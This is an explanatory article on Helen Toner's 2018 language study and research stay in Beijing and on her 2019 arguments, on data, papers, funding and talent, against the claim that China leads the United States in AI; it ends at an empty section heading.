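# Helen Toner's 2018 stay in Beijing and her views on China's AI

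## Who Helen Toner is and what she did in Beijing in 2018

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Washington. She heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies what new technologies mean for US national security. Before CSET existed, she spent most of 2018 in Beijing, where she studied Mandarin and met people who worked in AI. Since then, she has argued in testimony, articles and interviews against the claim that China leads the United States in AI overall, or soon will. Interviewers and reporters often mention the Beijing stay when they introduce her, and it gives her arguments some authority. How much authority it should give them depends partly on how long she stayed, what she did there, and how well she could follow a conversation in Chinese.

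Toner earned a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and a diploma in languages at the University of Melbourne. She then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, as a senior research analyst, advising policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy and strategy. While there, she was a lead co-author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and appeared a year later with 26 authors. After Beijing, she joined CSET at its founding in January 2019 as director of strategy, and completed a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown while working there. She also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She was CSET's interim executive director when the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed her in November 2025 and when she testified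 to the Senate in April 2026. CSET now lists her as executive director.

### Why she went

The fullest account of the stay comes from an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), published that July. Toner told the host, Robert Wiblin, that she had wanted for some years to work on AI and national security because that part of AI policy seemed important, fairly concrete and tractable. She had been doing some such work at Open Philanthropy when she decided to take a break and spend time in China.

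Toner's interest in China predated the public alarm about its AI. She had been teaching herself Mandarin for two or three years when she arrived in Beijing, so she started in about 2015 or 2016.

The alarm dates mostly from 2017. That July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan that aimed to keep level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people in Washington took the plan as a challenge. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a think tank report published that November, warned that the United States and China might continue to compete for primacy in AI, a technology likely to be integral to future warfare. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was predicting that China would soon overtake the United States, and in 2018 the investor Kai-Fu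 Lee made a similar case in a book. The broader politics added to the alarm. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* says that in Washington under President Trump, people invoked the Cold War almost daily and often spoke of an "arms race". As a rough measure of the change, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, an article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, cite fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018. Not everyone in Washington shared the worry. The same article quotes Dean Garfield, the president of a US technology trade group, who had called such fears "grounded in hysteria".

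### Classes, visa and Mandarin

Toner studied Mandarin for 20 hours a week on a language programme. In her remaining time she got to know people in AI, including two machine learning students at Tsinghua University, one of China's most prestigious. She therefore fitted the research part of her nine-month stay around the language course.

The course also let her live in China. She told Wiblin that it ran semester by semester, had almost no admission requirements, and cost about $2,000 a semester. Students who paid got a visa and could renew for more or less as many semesters as they liked. The Schwarzman Scholarship and the Yenching Academy, which both offer one-year master's degrees in Beijing, were more prestigious routes. Toner had co-written an article with Wiblin recommending the Schwarzman, but she thought the programme had a reputation for being insular and advised anyone who took it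 to make an effort to get involved outside the college. A language student has no such college, no research supervisor, and no institution to arrange introductions, so whom Toner met in AI would have depended a good deal on her own contacts and initiative.

Toner has said that she arrived with a decent Mandarin vocabulary "in theory" but very little practice talking to anyone. When someone replied to her, she wanted a minute to work out what they meant and another to compose an answer. That passed after a month or two. By the end of the year, she was pleased that she could manage most everyday conversations and get her meaning across on many subjects.

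Using Chinese professionally was harder. At a couple of conferences, she could sit in on conversations between Chinese participants, follow roughly what was going on and say fairly basic things, but she could not have given a talk. Her Chinese was also not good enough to take a university course taught in the language, which she considers the best way to learn about the country. She advises others to arrive with a foundation in the language and stay at least six months, or at least two years if learning it is their main purpose. Her own stay met the first standard but fell well short of the second.

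This limits what she could have learned at first hand. Someone who gets the gist of a conference conversation will notice which subjects come up and which do not, but will probably miss qualifications, technical detail and irony, and will depend on English speakers for anything intricate. In Chinese AI, English speakers disproportionately have ties to foreign universities and companies. Toner told Wiblin that she was "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on China.

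### How long she stayed, and in what capacity

Published accounts differ slightly on how long Toner stayed. The usual figure is nine months, which Wiblin gave when he introduced her in 2019. It also appears in her witness biography for a June 2019 hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. Both describe her as a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford University, studying the Chinese "AI ecosystem", meaning the companies, universities, researchers, investors and officials who develop and use AI there. In her written testimony for the same hearing, Toner was less exact, writing that she spent "most of 2018" in "independent research and study". An October 2024 profile in The Wire China, a news magazine, gave a longer figure, "a year in China".

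Two months at OpenAI probably explain why accounts of Toner's stay variously describe it as "nine months", "most of 2018" and "a year". Her entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), the booklet of biographies for a January 2019 AI conference she attended in Puerto Rico, mentions that she spent two months over the summer of 2018 as an AI policy associate at OpenAI. Her other biographies leave this out. OpenAI had its offices in San Francisco. If Toner left Beijing to work there, she could have lived in Beijing for nine months within a period of about eleven, and all three descriptions could be fair. Two university semesters without the summer break also come to roughly nine months. This is a reconstruction, since none of these accounts gives the month she arrived or the month she left.

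Toner's affiliation with GovAI appears to have been light. The group was very new. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had launched it as the Governance of AI Program in late 2017, and it took the name "Center" only during 2018. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Allan Dafoe, the group's director, counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, many of whom came to Oxford for spells of work. He listed more than ten pieces of research for the year. The one that dealt with China at length was Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which compared the 2017 plan with earlier Chinese technology plans and built an index of countries' AI potential. The list includes no study by Toner of the Chinese AI ecosystem.

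Dafoe does name her once, under public engagement, for the *Foreign Affairs* article she wrote with Ding and another GovAI researcher, Remco Zwetsloot. It is the clearest published product of her time as an affiliate. *China AI Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI reading list, dates the article to 16 November 2018, so it came out towards the end of the stay or just after it. The article reviews Kai-Fu Lee's book rather than reporting on interviews in Beijing. Toner seems never to have turned any notes from her meetings there into a research paper, so readers who want to know what she learned have to rely on what she said later, mostly in interviews in 2019.

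The conference booklet of January 2019 and the USCC biography of that June also credit Toner with writing for the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Neither gives a title, date or subject. If the booklet is right, the piece appeared by January 2019, so 2018 is a reasonable guess. Dafoe's report doesn't mention it, and CSET's current biography, which names *Foreign Affairs*, the *Economist* and *TIME*, omits the *People's Daily*. The article itself could show what Toner was willing to say about AI to a Chinese audience and what a party newspaper was willing to print, but the listing alone is no evidence of her views.

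### The offer from CSET

Toner was still in China, in what she called "learn and explore mode", when she heard about an opening at a new think tank in Washington. Its leader was to be Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. He knew both the technology and the people in government who were asking about it. Georgetown University agreed to house the centre, with strong support from the dean of its School of Foreign Service. Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer, gave $55 million, its largest grant until then. It also funded GovAI's parent institute, so it supported her work before, during and after her stay in Beijing.

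Toner told Wiblin that the new centre, CSET, was needed because officials had to react to AI without the time or technical background to tell good analysis from cliché. CSET would do that analysis for them and train people who could move between machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) and national security. It decided to work almost entirely on AI for its first two years. It also hired a team of data scientists to gather public material, such as research papers, investment records and job postings. It believed the intelligence agencies were neglecting this material because it was not secret. Much of the early demand from officials concerned competition with China.

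Toner called the job "such an obvious choice". It offered her the subject she had wanted for years and the audience she most wanted to reach. It is unclear exactly when she accepted, but she told Wiblin, a couple of weeks after her June 2019 testimony, that she had spent the past six to nine months setting the centre up. That means the work began somewhere between the autumn and the end of 2018, perhaps before she had left Beijing. She was in Washington by about the turn of the year. In February 2019 CNAS published Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a study of Chinese thinking on AI based partly on four trips he had made to China in the second half of 2018. Allen thanked both Toner and Matheny for their comments on it.

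Toner expected her months in Beijing to count against her more than her Australian passport when she sought a US security clearance. She was not yet a US citizen and would have to become one before she could apply for the clearances relevant to her. She understood that investigators worry most about close and continuing contact with foreign nationals, and she hoped that people who had lived in China to learn could satisfy them by not keeping in touch with those they had met there. This is awkward for a government that wants to understand China. Toner told Wiblin that many of the Americans who work on the country every day have spent little time there, if any. Her nine months there and conversational Mandarin set her apart. When Wiblin asked whether even an amateur's knowledge of China helped a career in Washington, she said the cynical answer was yes.

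## What she saw and heard in Beijing

Toner has described her time in Beijing mostly in two long interviews from 2019. Julia Galef published the first, *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence*, in April as an episode of her podcast, Rationally Speaking. The second is the July interview by Wiblin and Harris. Some of what Toner reported is based on daily life in the city and some on a handful of conversations. Her comments on Western reporting draw largely on other people's expertise, which the stay helped her find.

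### Baidu

One of Toner's clearest changes of mind was about Baidu, which runs China's main search engine. People in the West tend to call it "the Google of China", and she told Galef that the name brings to mind Google's other products, such as Gmail, Google Maps and Android. In Beijing she found that Baidu had little to match these products. It led in search because Google had withdrawn from the country. Hardly anyone used its maps app, and the most popular one came from a different company. It had no equivalent of Gmail or Google Docs. She also heard plenty of stories about bad management and internal fiefdoms. She still counted Baidu among China's largest technology companies, but she was much less impressed with it and expected much less of it in future.

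Toner offered this as an impression she could not verify. Someone who lives in a city for nine months learns which apps people use, and she told Wiblin that she came to understand better how people there regarded the various companies and their products. This is weaker evidence about Baidu's AI, since a company can make an unpopular maps app and still have a good research laboratory. The stories of mismanagement bear more directly on what Baidu was likely to achieve, but she heard them second-hand, and people tell such stories about most large companies.

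Eight years later, her low expectations look about half right. In announcing its results for the third quarter of 2026, Baidu (2026) calls itself "a leading AI company". *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the results for the Chinese site DoNews, puts AI revenue at 13.2 billion yuan. That was 53% of the revenue of Baidu's general business, and the third quarter in a row above half. The growth came mainly from cloud infrastructure (renting out computing power), where revenue rose 94% in a year to 8.2 billion yuan. Baidu's other AI businesses did less well. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), a financial news brief, puts revenue from AI applications at 2.6 billion yuan, about the same as a year earlier, and revenue from AI-based marketing services at 2.4 billion, down 15%. These figures fit Toner's complaint in the 2019 interview fairly well, since it was mostly about products. But Baidu's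 main app still had 604 million monthly users in September.

Baidu has also lost ground in large language models, machine learning systems trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and program. In August 2026 its managers said that ERNIE, Baidu's family of models, would return to the industry's top tier, as TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reported. They were in effect admitting that it had dropped out. In November the company let anyone download a version of its newest model, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) attributes the change largely to the popularity of open models from rivals such as DeepSeek.

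Some Chinese critics are harsher than Toner was. 三点水's (2026) commentary *百度离AI又远了一步* (roughly, "Baidu is another step further from AI") argues that Baidu started early on almost every big trend in the industry but seldom benefited. It places Baidu behind ByteDance and Alibaba in monthly users of AI models, and treats driverless taxis as its one remaining solid achievement. But on 31 March 2026, around a hundred of the taxis stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan and blocked several main routes. Baidu suspended the service across the city, and by July the cars had almost disappeared from its streets. The business kept growing elsewhere, and 杨 reports that it had reached 30 cities by October.

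Anyone listening to Toner in 2019 would have been right to stop treating Baidu as a stand-in for Chinese AI, but wrong to conclude that the company would drop out of the field. She could not have learned in Beijing in 2018 to watch DeepSeek instead, because it did not yet exist.

### The professors

Toner also tried to find out what Chinese AI scientists thought about the consequences of their work, but she had only about five extended conversations with them. She also went to conferences, where she found it much harder to have a substantive discussion.

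She told Galef that her conversations with AI researchers in the West often turned to how the technology would affect society. The researchers seldom agreed with her entirely, but they had usually thought about the question and had some idea of what might go well or badly. The Chinese professors didn't pursue the subject. They told her that AI would be a very good tool and would do what its users wanted. When she asked about risks, they said they hadn't really thought about them.

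Toner thought the explanation might be that people in China learn very young that strong opinions about how society should be are dangerous, and that the important thing is to fall in line and do one's job. But she also thought she might have met an unrepresentative few, or that the professors might have felt uncomfortable with a strange foreigner who asked strange questions. Galef suggested that the Western debate about AI risk, which Elon Musk and others had amplified, had not reached China. Toner doubted that this fully explained it. Many of the Western conversations she had in mind took place before the debate was widespread, and researchers who dismissed the more dramatic dangers would often say that they worried about employment instead. None of the professors in China mentioned employment, which surprised her a little.

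That omission is notable because people can wonder whether machines will take their jobs without having followed a Western debate. But it could reflect either indifference or caution. Toner told Wiblin that outsiders underestimate how far the Communist Party puts stability and control first, and mass unemployment is a threat to stability. People also had everyday reasons for caution, since censors could stop a message on WeChat, China's main chat app, from reaching a friend. In *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast with Toner and Elsa Kania, by then also at CSET, Toner said that living in China had made it very clear to her that other people could read one's messages. A professor used to those conditions had little reason to speculate in front of a visitor about the dangers of a national priority.

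Within months, some Chinese institutions were discussing the subject in public. In 2019 they issued the Beijing AI Principles, which commit their supporters to using AI for the good of humanity and controlling its risks. The podcast's host, Ariel Conn, thought the principles were among the strongest she had seen, but her guests were less impressed. Toner objected that they had no enforcement mechanism. Kania said that their release in English suggested they were partly meant for foreign readers, and that the government's involvement shaped most work on AI ethics in China. The principles show that AI risk was a respectable topic in Beijing by 2019, but they are weak evidence of what working scientists believed.

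Stronger evidence came later, when Chinese scientists signed public statements about AI's dangers. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2024 several senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in a statement from a meeting in Beijing. It called for red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval.

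The signatories were prominent people who chose to sign, so they don't represent ordinary professors any better than Toner's five conversations did. But they are evidence against the idea that a Chinese upbringing keeps scientists from forming views on AI and society. Galef's suggestion that the debate had not yet arrived looks more plausible in hindsight than it did to Toner. Wariness is also still a possible explanation, since by 2024 the Chinese government was itself talking about AI safety, so scientists could raise the subject at less risk to themselves.

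### The students

Toner asked the two students she had befriended at Tsinghua where they hoped to do their summer internships. Both thought American companies were obviously by far the best places to go. That made internships there extremely competitive, so the students assumed they probably wouldn't get one.

Toner told Wiblin this story to explain why she thought the United States would keep its lead in attracting AI researchers unless it threw that lead away. She said people inside the country easily overlook how much others want to come. She then cited figures on the migration of inventors, which support her argument far more than the anecdote does.

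Two friends' answer can't show what Chinese students in general preferred, and students who befriend a foreigner in Beijing probably lean further towards the West than their classmates. Still, the friends' answer is more credible than a reply to an opinion poll would be. Toner had asked a practical question about the summer rather than which country was ahead in AI, so the students had no national position to defend, and they had a personal interest in ranking employers correctly.

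However, if students at one of China's best universities expected American companies to turn them down, many able people were going to train at Chinese companies, whatever their first choice. Internships also last only a few months, and a student who wants one at an American company can still plan a career in China. Toner did expect China to get gradually better at keeping its own best people, but she could not see it becoming a hub for talented people from other countries without massive political change.

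### The missing race

Toner came to Beijing when there was much talk in Washington of an AI race. When Wiblin asked whether the Chinese government regarded AI as a military or an economic matter, she said its messaging was almost entirely economic. She had found it interesting that there was "so little discussion of arms races or AI races there", and said people talked instead about how to take advantage of a great potential boon. She warned that it was hard to draw strong conclusions about the government's motives from its public messaging.

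In the same exchange, Toner readily agreed that the Chinese government was making a huge push to lead the world in machine learning, and said its effort was more concerted and serious than the US government's. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kania described long-term Chinese work on drone swarms, unmanned submarines and missiles with growing autonomy, although to her knowledge the armed forces had not yet deployed much AI. The 2017 national plan covers the military in less detail than the economy and society, so a foreigner in Beijing who listened to public discussion would have heard mainly about growth.

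Kania and Toner both thought that China had drawn up its AI plan partly because the Obama administration had published a white paper and a research plan on AI in 2016. Americans then worried that China had a strategy and the United States did not, which Toner found "a little bit farcical". Kania added that the Chinese government had never, so far as she could tell, translated its plan into English, and that she and some colleagues had organised a translation themselves. In her view, much of the plan's language about leading the world was meant for officials at home, and Chinese technology plans often use such language.

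Toner noticed a difference in how the two countries talked about AI. She was in a reasonable position to notice it, even with limited Chinese. Her observation makes it harder to believe that China had loudly declared a race and that Americans were merely answering, but it doesn't show which country was ahead. American politicians still talk about a race. Brookings' more recent podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with President Trump saying of AI, "We are leading China by a lot."

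### Social credit and Xinjiang

The stay also changed how Toner read Western news about China. She told Wiblin that she had learned who worked on these questions and whose opinions were more thoughtful. Many of those people lived elsewhere in China, in the West or in South-East Asia, and she kept following them on Twitter. In the Rationally Speaking interview, she said that the China specialists she followed considered Western coverage of the social credit system distorted but coverage of the repression in Xinjiang accurate.

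The social credit system is a loose collection of government schemes for recording whether people and companies obey rules and pay their debts. In 2018 it consisted mostly of blacklists, such as one for people who had ignored court orders to pay, and trials in particular cities. Western reports often described something like a single score that a computer would assign to every citizen. Toner thought these reports overblown, but she worried that people would take her to mean nothing was wrong. She told Wiblin that the government had "quite concerning plans", which were still at the prototype stage. She was irritated that people treated social credit as the whole of Chinese state control when it was a fairly small part, alongside mass surveillance, censorship and the camps.

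The camps were in Xinjiang, a north-western region where the government had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kania cited estimates of more than a million. She described facial recognition aimed at ethnic minorities, software that combined data about individuals, and coercion that needed no advanced technology. Toner, too, called AI only a small part of the surveillance there. Still, the surveillance in Xinjiang made her reconsider her earlier work on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose framing had excluded state surveillance because those involved wanted a report that people everywhere could support, with villains nobody would defend. By 2019 she thought it would be much harder to draw such a line.

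Of everything Toner reported, her view of Xinjiang drew least on what she could see in Beijing. She experienced censorship directly, including the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. She also felt very safe in China, where there was little petty crime, and told Wiblin that this was a real benefit to weigh against privacy and political freedom. But for the larger picture she relied on specialists. Their verdicts on the two stories differ, which is mildly reassuring, because someone who wanted to excuse the Chinese government or alarm Washington would have treated both stories the same way. Toner told Wiblin that she would keep posting about Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests, although it probably hurt her chances of getting another visa.

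People in Washington often told her that Chinese repression threatened American security, partly because Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems abroad, but she had not heard a full version of the argument that she found compelling. She thought the United States should perhaps respond on human rights grounds instead. She also thought repression might limit China's reach, because a government so concerned with controlling its own population would have less attention and money for international affairs. But she conceded that tools built for use at home might help China abroad.

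### How much she claimed to know

Toner said these observations changed her views in many small ways, with Baidu standing out because that change was so clear. When Wiblin asked whether anyone could learn much about a country in nine months, she called the stay extremely valuable, but she declined to call herself an expert and had no list of top tips for understanding Chinese AI policy. She had gained a better sense of how people saw the big companies, what they tended to talk about or avoid, and how censorship worked. She said it was as good a sense as one could get in the time, "which is not very good, but better than nothing, hopefully".

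## Her arguments from published evidence, 2018 and 2019

Toner first argued in print against the claim of Chinese AI dominance in the November 2018 review she wrote with Zwetsloot and Ding. She returned to the subject on 7 June 2019, when she, Ding and Kania were the three witnesses on AI at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). She explained more of her reasoning in interviews that year. Most of her evidence came from statistics, press reports and colleagues' work, and very little came from Beijing. A good deal of it was about the United States.

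### The case for Chinese dominance

Kai-Fu Lee had far more first-hand knowledge of Chinese AI than his three reviewers. He had led Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and then Google's business in China before founding Sinovation Ventures, one of the country's biggest venture capital firms. In *AI Superpowers*, he argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in both developing and deploying AI.

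As Zwetsloot and colleagues present it, Lee's argument depends on two changes. One is a move from an "age of discovery" to an "age of implementation". Lee thought recent progress in AI came almost entirely from a single breakthrough, deep learning, a family of machine learning methods loosely inspired by the connections between neurons in the brain. He thought most of the difficult abstract work was done and the remaining task was to turn algorithms into businesses. China's weakness in fundamental research would therefore matter less, and its many competent engineers and ambitious entrepreneurs more. In Lee's account, these entrepreneurs would take on messy physical work that Silicon Valley avoided. Dianping, for example, began as a restaurant review site, then built its own payment platform and a delivery staff on scooters. Its American counterpart, Yelp, tried delivery but went back to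 reviews.

The other change is from expertise to data. Lee argued that once a company has enough computing power and engineering talent, the quantity of data determines how well its algorithms work. China has more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and they use apps such as WeChat to book doctors' appointments, file taxes and pay for almost everything. Lee called the country the "Saudi Arabia of data". He also said its government's willingness to spend billions on new technology was effective, if wasteful.

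In 2017 Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The State Council's plan of that year has the same three dates, so Schmidt may have taken its timetable at face value. But his prediction for 2025 went further than the plan, which aimed for China to lead the world only in some fields by then.

Toner and her co-authors thought Lee's account of Chinese technology companies was excellent and did not dispute that the entrepreneurs were formidable. They challenged his other premises.

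### Data

In the Rationally Speaking interview, Toner gave Galef the data argument as an example of a simple idea that had stuck in Washington. The argument is that machine learning needs data, and China's larger population and weaker privacy controls will give its companies and government more of it, so China has a built-in advantage in AI. She thought each step was partly true, but that the argument wrongly generalizes from consumer data to data of every kind.

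Her best illustration, from the Future of Life Institute podcast, was Taobao, a Chinese shopping site similar to Amazon. A company with the purchase histories of several hundred million Taobao customers can train a system to predict a customer's next purchase from earlier ones, adjusting it until its predictions match what people bought. The system will become very good at predicting what Chinese shoppers buy on Taobao. But suppose an army wants software that finds vehicles in aerial pictures, which was roughly the aim of the Pentagon's Project Maven. That software has to take in an image and produce a label. Purchase histories contain neither, so even ten times as many would not help. The army needs overhead pictures, and Toner thought the United States had a large lead in those because its forces had far more bases and sensors in far more places. She told the commissioners that even if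 Chinese privacy rules stayed much laxer than American ones, the main consequence might be that Chinese companies sold things to Chinese consumers more effectively.

She admitted two complications when she spoke to Wiblin and Harris. The first was transfer learning, in which developers train a system on one set of data and then retrain it on a smaller set from a different problem. A system that has learned to recognise shapes in ordinary photographs may need fewer aerial pictures than an untrained one. Lee's argument therefore partly holds where two tasks have something in common, but shopping records and aerial pictures have very little.

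Language was the more serious complication. Toner allowed that the chat logs of huge numbers of people might help with some kinds of language understanding, and a system that understands language has many more uses than one that predicts purchases. Wiblin asked about systems that learned language and general reasoning and could then take on unfamiliar tasks. Toner answered that this was interesting to read about at weekends but no part of her day job. This was the biggest gap in her argument, because large language models later came fairly close to what Wiblin had described. But it isn't obvious that such models gave China an advantage. Toner had told Galef, with some exaggeration, that the whole internet was in English, so there would have been plenty of text outside China to train them on.

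She had several smaller objections. Tencent, which owns WeChat, reportedly struggled to combine data held by its different departments. American companies had users all over the world, often at least as many as their Chinese rivals. Some systems also make their own training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became a better player by playing only against itself. Few practical problems are like Go, where a computer can apply the rules perfectly and see who won. Ding gave the commissioners the more practical example of Waymo, which trained its self-driving cars partly on millions of simulated miles.

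Toner and Ding also doubted that Chinese companies could do as they liked with personal data. Toner's testimony describes a Chinese standard on personal information, in effect from May 2018, which drew heavily on the European Union's privacy law but was somewhat more permissive. The standard did not stop the government from watching its citizens. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Ding made the same distinction between privacy from companies, which Chinese consumers cared about, and privacy from the state. Vanian also compares a Chinese database of more than a billion facial images with the FBI's, which had over 640 million. Kania agreed with Toner that people exaggerated China's data advantage but thought it could be real in medicine and genetics.

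### Research and paper counts

The reviewers disputed Lee's "age of implementation", arguing that he had the history of deep learning wrong. Its conceptual foundations were decades old, and later researchers had found clever ways to implement the old ideas and to exploit faster hardware and larger data sets. These small and medium-sized innovations were still continuing in 2018. If so, laboratories that did fundamental research would keep making advances that entrepreneurs could not, and Lee conceded that the United States was well ahead in such research.

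This is a good reply to the idea that discovery was over, but it leaves open how much a lead in discovery is worth to a country when AI researchers publish so quickly. When a commissioner invited Ding to argue against himself, Ding said that people might pay too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, meaning how widely an economy takes up a technology. The United States could remain the better inventor while China put some inventions to use faster. Lee believed something close to this. Ding remained more optimistic about the United States, partly because he expected it to take more care over accidents that would make people distrust the technology.

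People who thought China was already ahead in research often pointed out that it published more papers on deep learning. Toner told Galef that this measure had some value, but that people quoted it without context. Some counts seemed to identify Chinese papers by the authors' surnames, which would credit China with the work of Americans of Chinese descent. It was also unclear which country should get credit for a Chinese citizen at an American university. Raw counts don't measure quality, and Chinese academics could have stronger reasons to publish a lot. Her evidence for this last point was thin. A chemistry student spending a month in Shanghai had told her that the professor's salary there depended on how many papers the laboratory published.

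The objection about surnames doesn't apply to every count. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, assigned papers in its 2018 edition by each author's organisation, and it still counted more AI papers from China than from the United States in every year since 2006. The objection about quality is much stronger. In his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding cited the same report's finding that in 2016 Chinese AI papers received 15% fewer citations than the world average and American ones 83% more. He found a similar pattern in patents. Only 4% of the AI patent applications first filed in China were later filed in another country, against 32% for the United States. Citations reflect habit and personal connections as well as merit, but it is hard to attribute a gap that wide to habit and connections alone.

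### State funding

Lee admired the Chinese government's big technology programmes. His reviewers, Zwetsloot and colleagues, replied that such programmes usually deliver less than they promise, and their main example was a fund for the semiconductor industry. Allen and Kania had cited its $150 billion as evidence that China was good at building up strategic industries, but the reviewers pointed out that the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, or 8% of the total. Samsung's semiconductor business alone spent nearly $27 billion on plant and equipment in 2017. The reviewers added that Chinese officials had often used large scientific programmes as a pretext to move money from good laboratories to well-connected ones.

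The figures show that a Chinese headline number shouldn't be treated as money spent. They don't show that the $12 billion was wasted or that the rest would never follow, and a fund for chip factories is only an indirect guide to government support for machine learning. Ding's testimony includes more direct figures on AI. One Chinese ministry planned to spend $950 million a year on strategic AI projects, while the US government had spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. He thought corporate spending was probably far larger than either, and American companies had a large lead there. Of the 20 software and computer services companies that spent most on research in 2018, twelve were American and three were Chinese.

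In her testimony, Toner called fundamental research the backbone of the American advantage. She complained that the federal government had made no major effort to strengthen it since the deep learning boom began, whereas many other countries had, "especially China". This fits her remark to Wiblin that China was making the more serious push. She asked Congress for more money for basic research, and for the government's standards institute to work on AI.

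Toner argued that China was trying harder but was still behind. She told the commissioners that Kania had done outstanding work on what China intended and Ding on what it could do. She said the available indicators suggested that China had "not yet had significant success". Kania, sitting beside her, objected that some military projects were already producing results, such as using machine learning to interpret satellite images. Kania also thought that China might have a major advantage in talent in ten or twenty years.

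### Talent

Toner saw talent as the area where the United States was strongest and was also doing itself the most damage. In her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she cited official figures for 2015. Of the computer scientists working in the United States, 59% of those with doctorates and 51% of those with master's degrees were born abroad. More than 85% of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering said they intended to stay after graduating, and records from five and ten years later suggested that nearly as many did.

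These figures cover computer scientists and engineers in general because Toner had none for AI researchers. When a commissioner asked how many Chinese students and workers were in American AI, she could offer only a half-remembered estimate that they made up about 20% of workers in Silicon Valley. He replied that he learned nothing from this. The stay rates also exclude everyone who never left China. But most of the Chinese students they cover stayed in the United States, contrary to the common worry that such students learn what they can and go home. Toner pointed out that while they were working in America they were not working in China.

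The last page of her written testimony is a chart of inventors moving between countries, which she took from *Global Talent Flows*, a 2016 paper by Kerr, Kerr, Özden and Parsons. She told Wiblin and Harris, "I'm just eyeballing this chart", and estimated that China had a net loss of around 50,000 people "a year", most countries were near zero, and the United States had a net gain of around 190,000.

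The words "a year" are probably a mistake. Toner's testimony gives no period for the chart, but a yearly gain of 190,000 patent holders is very hard to believe. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, had a general cap of 85,000 new visas a year across all professions, and few recipients hold patents. The figures make much more sense as totals over several years. The yearly flow of inventors would then be much smaller than Wiblin's listeners would have thought, but the American gain would still be nearly four times the Chinese loss. Toner said that inventors were not the same as AI researchers, and that she was only guessing that a chart of AI researchers would look similar. The only evidence here that she had collected herself came from two friends at Tsinghua, who would have preferred American internships.

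She concluded that the United States should, among other things, lift the limits on visas for AI workers and give students a clear path to permanent residence. China was trying to bring scientists home through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan, while the United States was making it harder for them to come, with long delays for Chinese science students. She called American restrictions on top Chinese researchers "a dream come true for the Chinese government". She told Wiblin that easing the restrictions was the obvious policy if one ignored politics, but that the politics were terrible.

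### Electricity and nuclear weapons

Toner thought the arms race framing misdescribed the technology. One can ask whether a country can build a nuclear weapon, how many it has and of what types. Those questions don't suit AI, which is a collection of methods that gradually improve all kinds of software. She preferred to compare AI with electricity, a general purpose technology, meaning one that can affect every sector of an economy. Electricity changed armies mainly through communications, transport and supply, and hardly at all through electric weapons. Asking who will "get" AI first seemed to her as odd as asking who got electricity first, and she thought the useful question was who would use AI widely, and for what.

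She also thought the framing was dangerous. The 2018 review warns that governments in a hurry could deploy accident-prone weapons or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. Lee agreed with much of this, and compared competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. His reviewers complained that he made these points only in the final chapter of a book whose title and tone suggested the opposite.

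The comparison with electricity has limits, some of which Toner acknowledged. Electricity had nothing like the research community that develops machine learning, and she had not studied the history closely, though she was looking for books on it shortly before the interview. Wiblin suggested that countries which electrified early grew richer, and that this may have helped their colonial ambitions. So a general purpose technology can shift power between states even if no state wins a race to develop it. Toner accepted that armies have to worry about what their rivals are developing, and that Americans had previously underestimated how fast China could build up its forces. The comparison also gives some support to Lee's view, because if wide use is what counts, a country with energetic companies and good-enough engineers may do very well without making the discoveries.

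### Why she opposed broad restrictions

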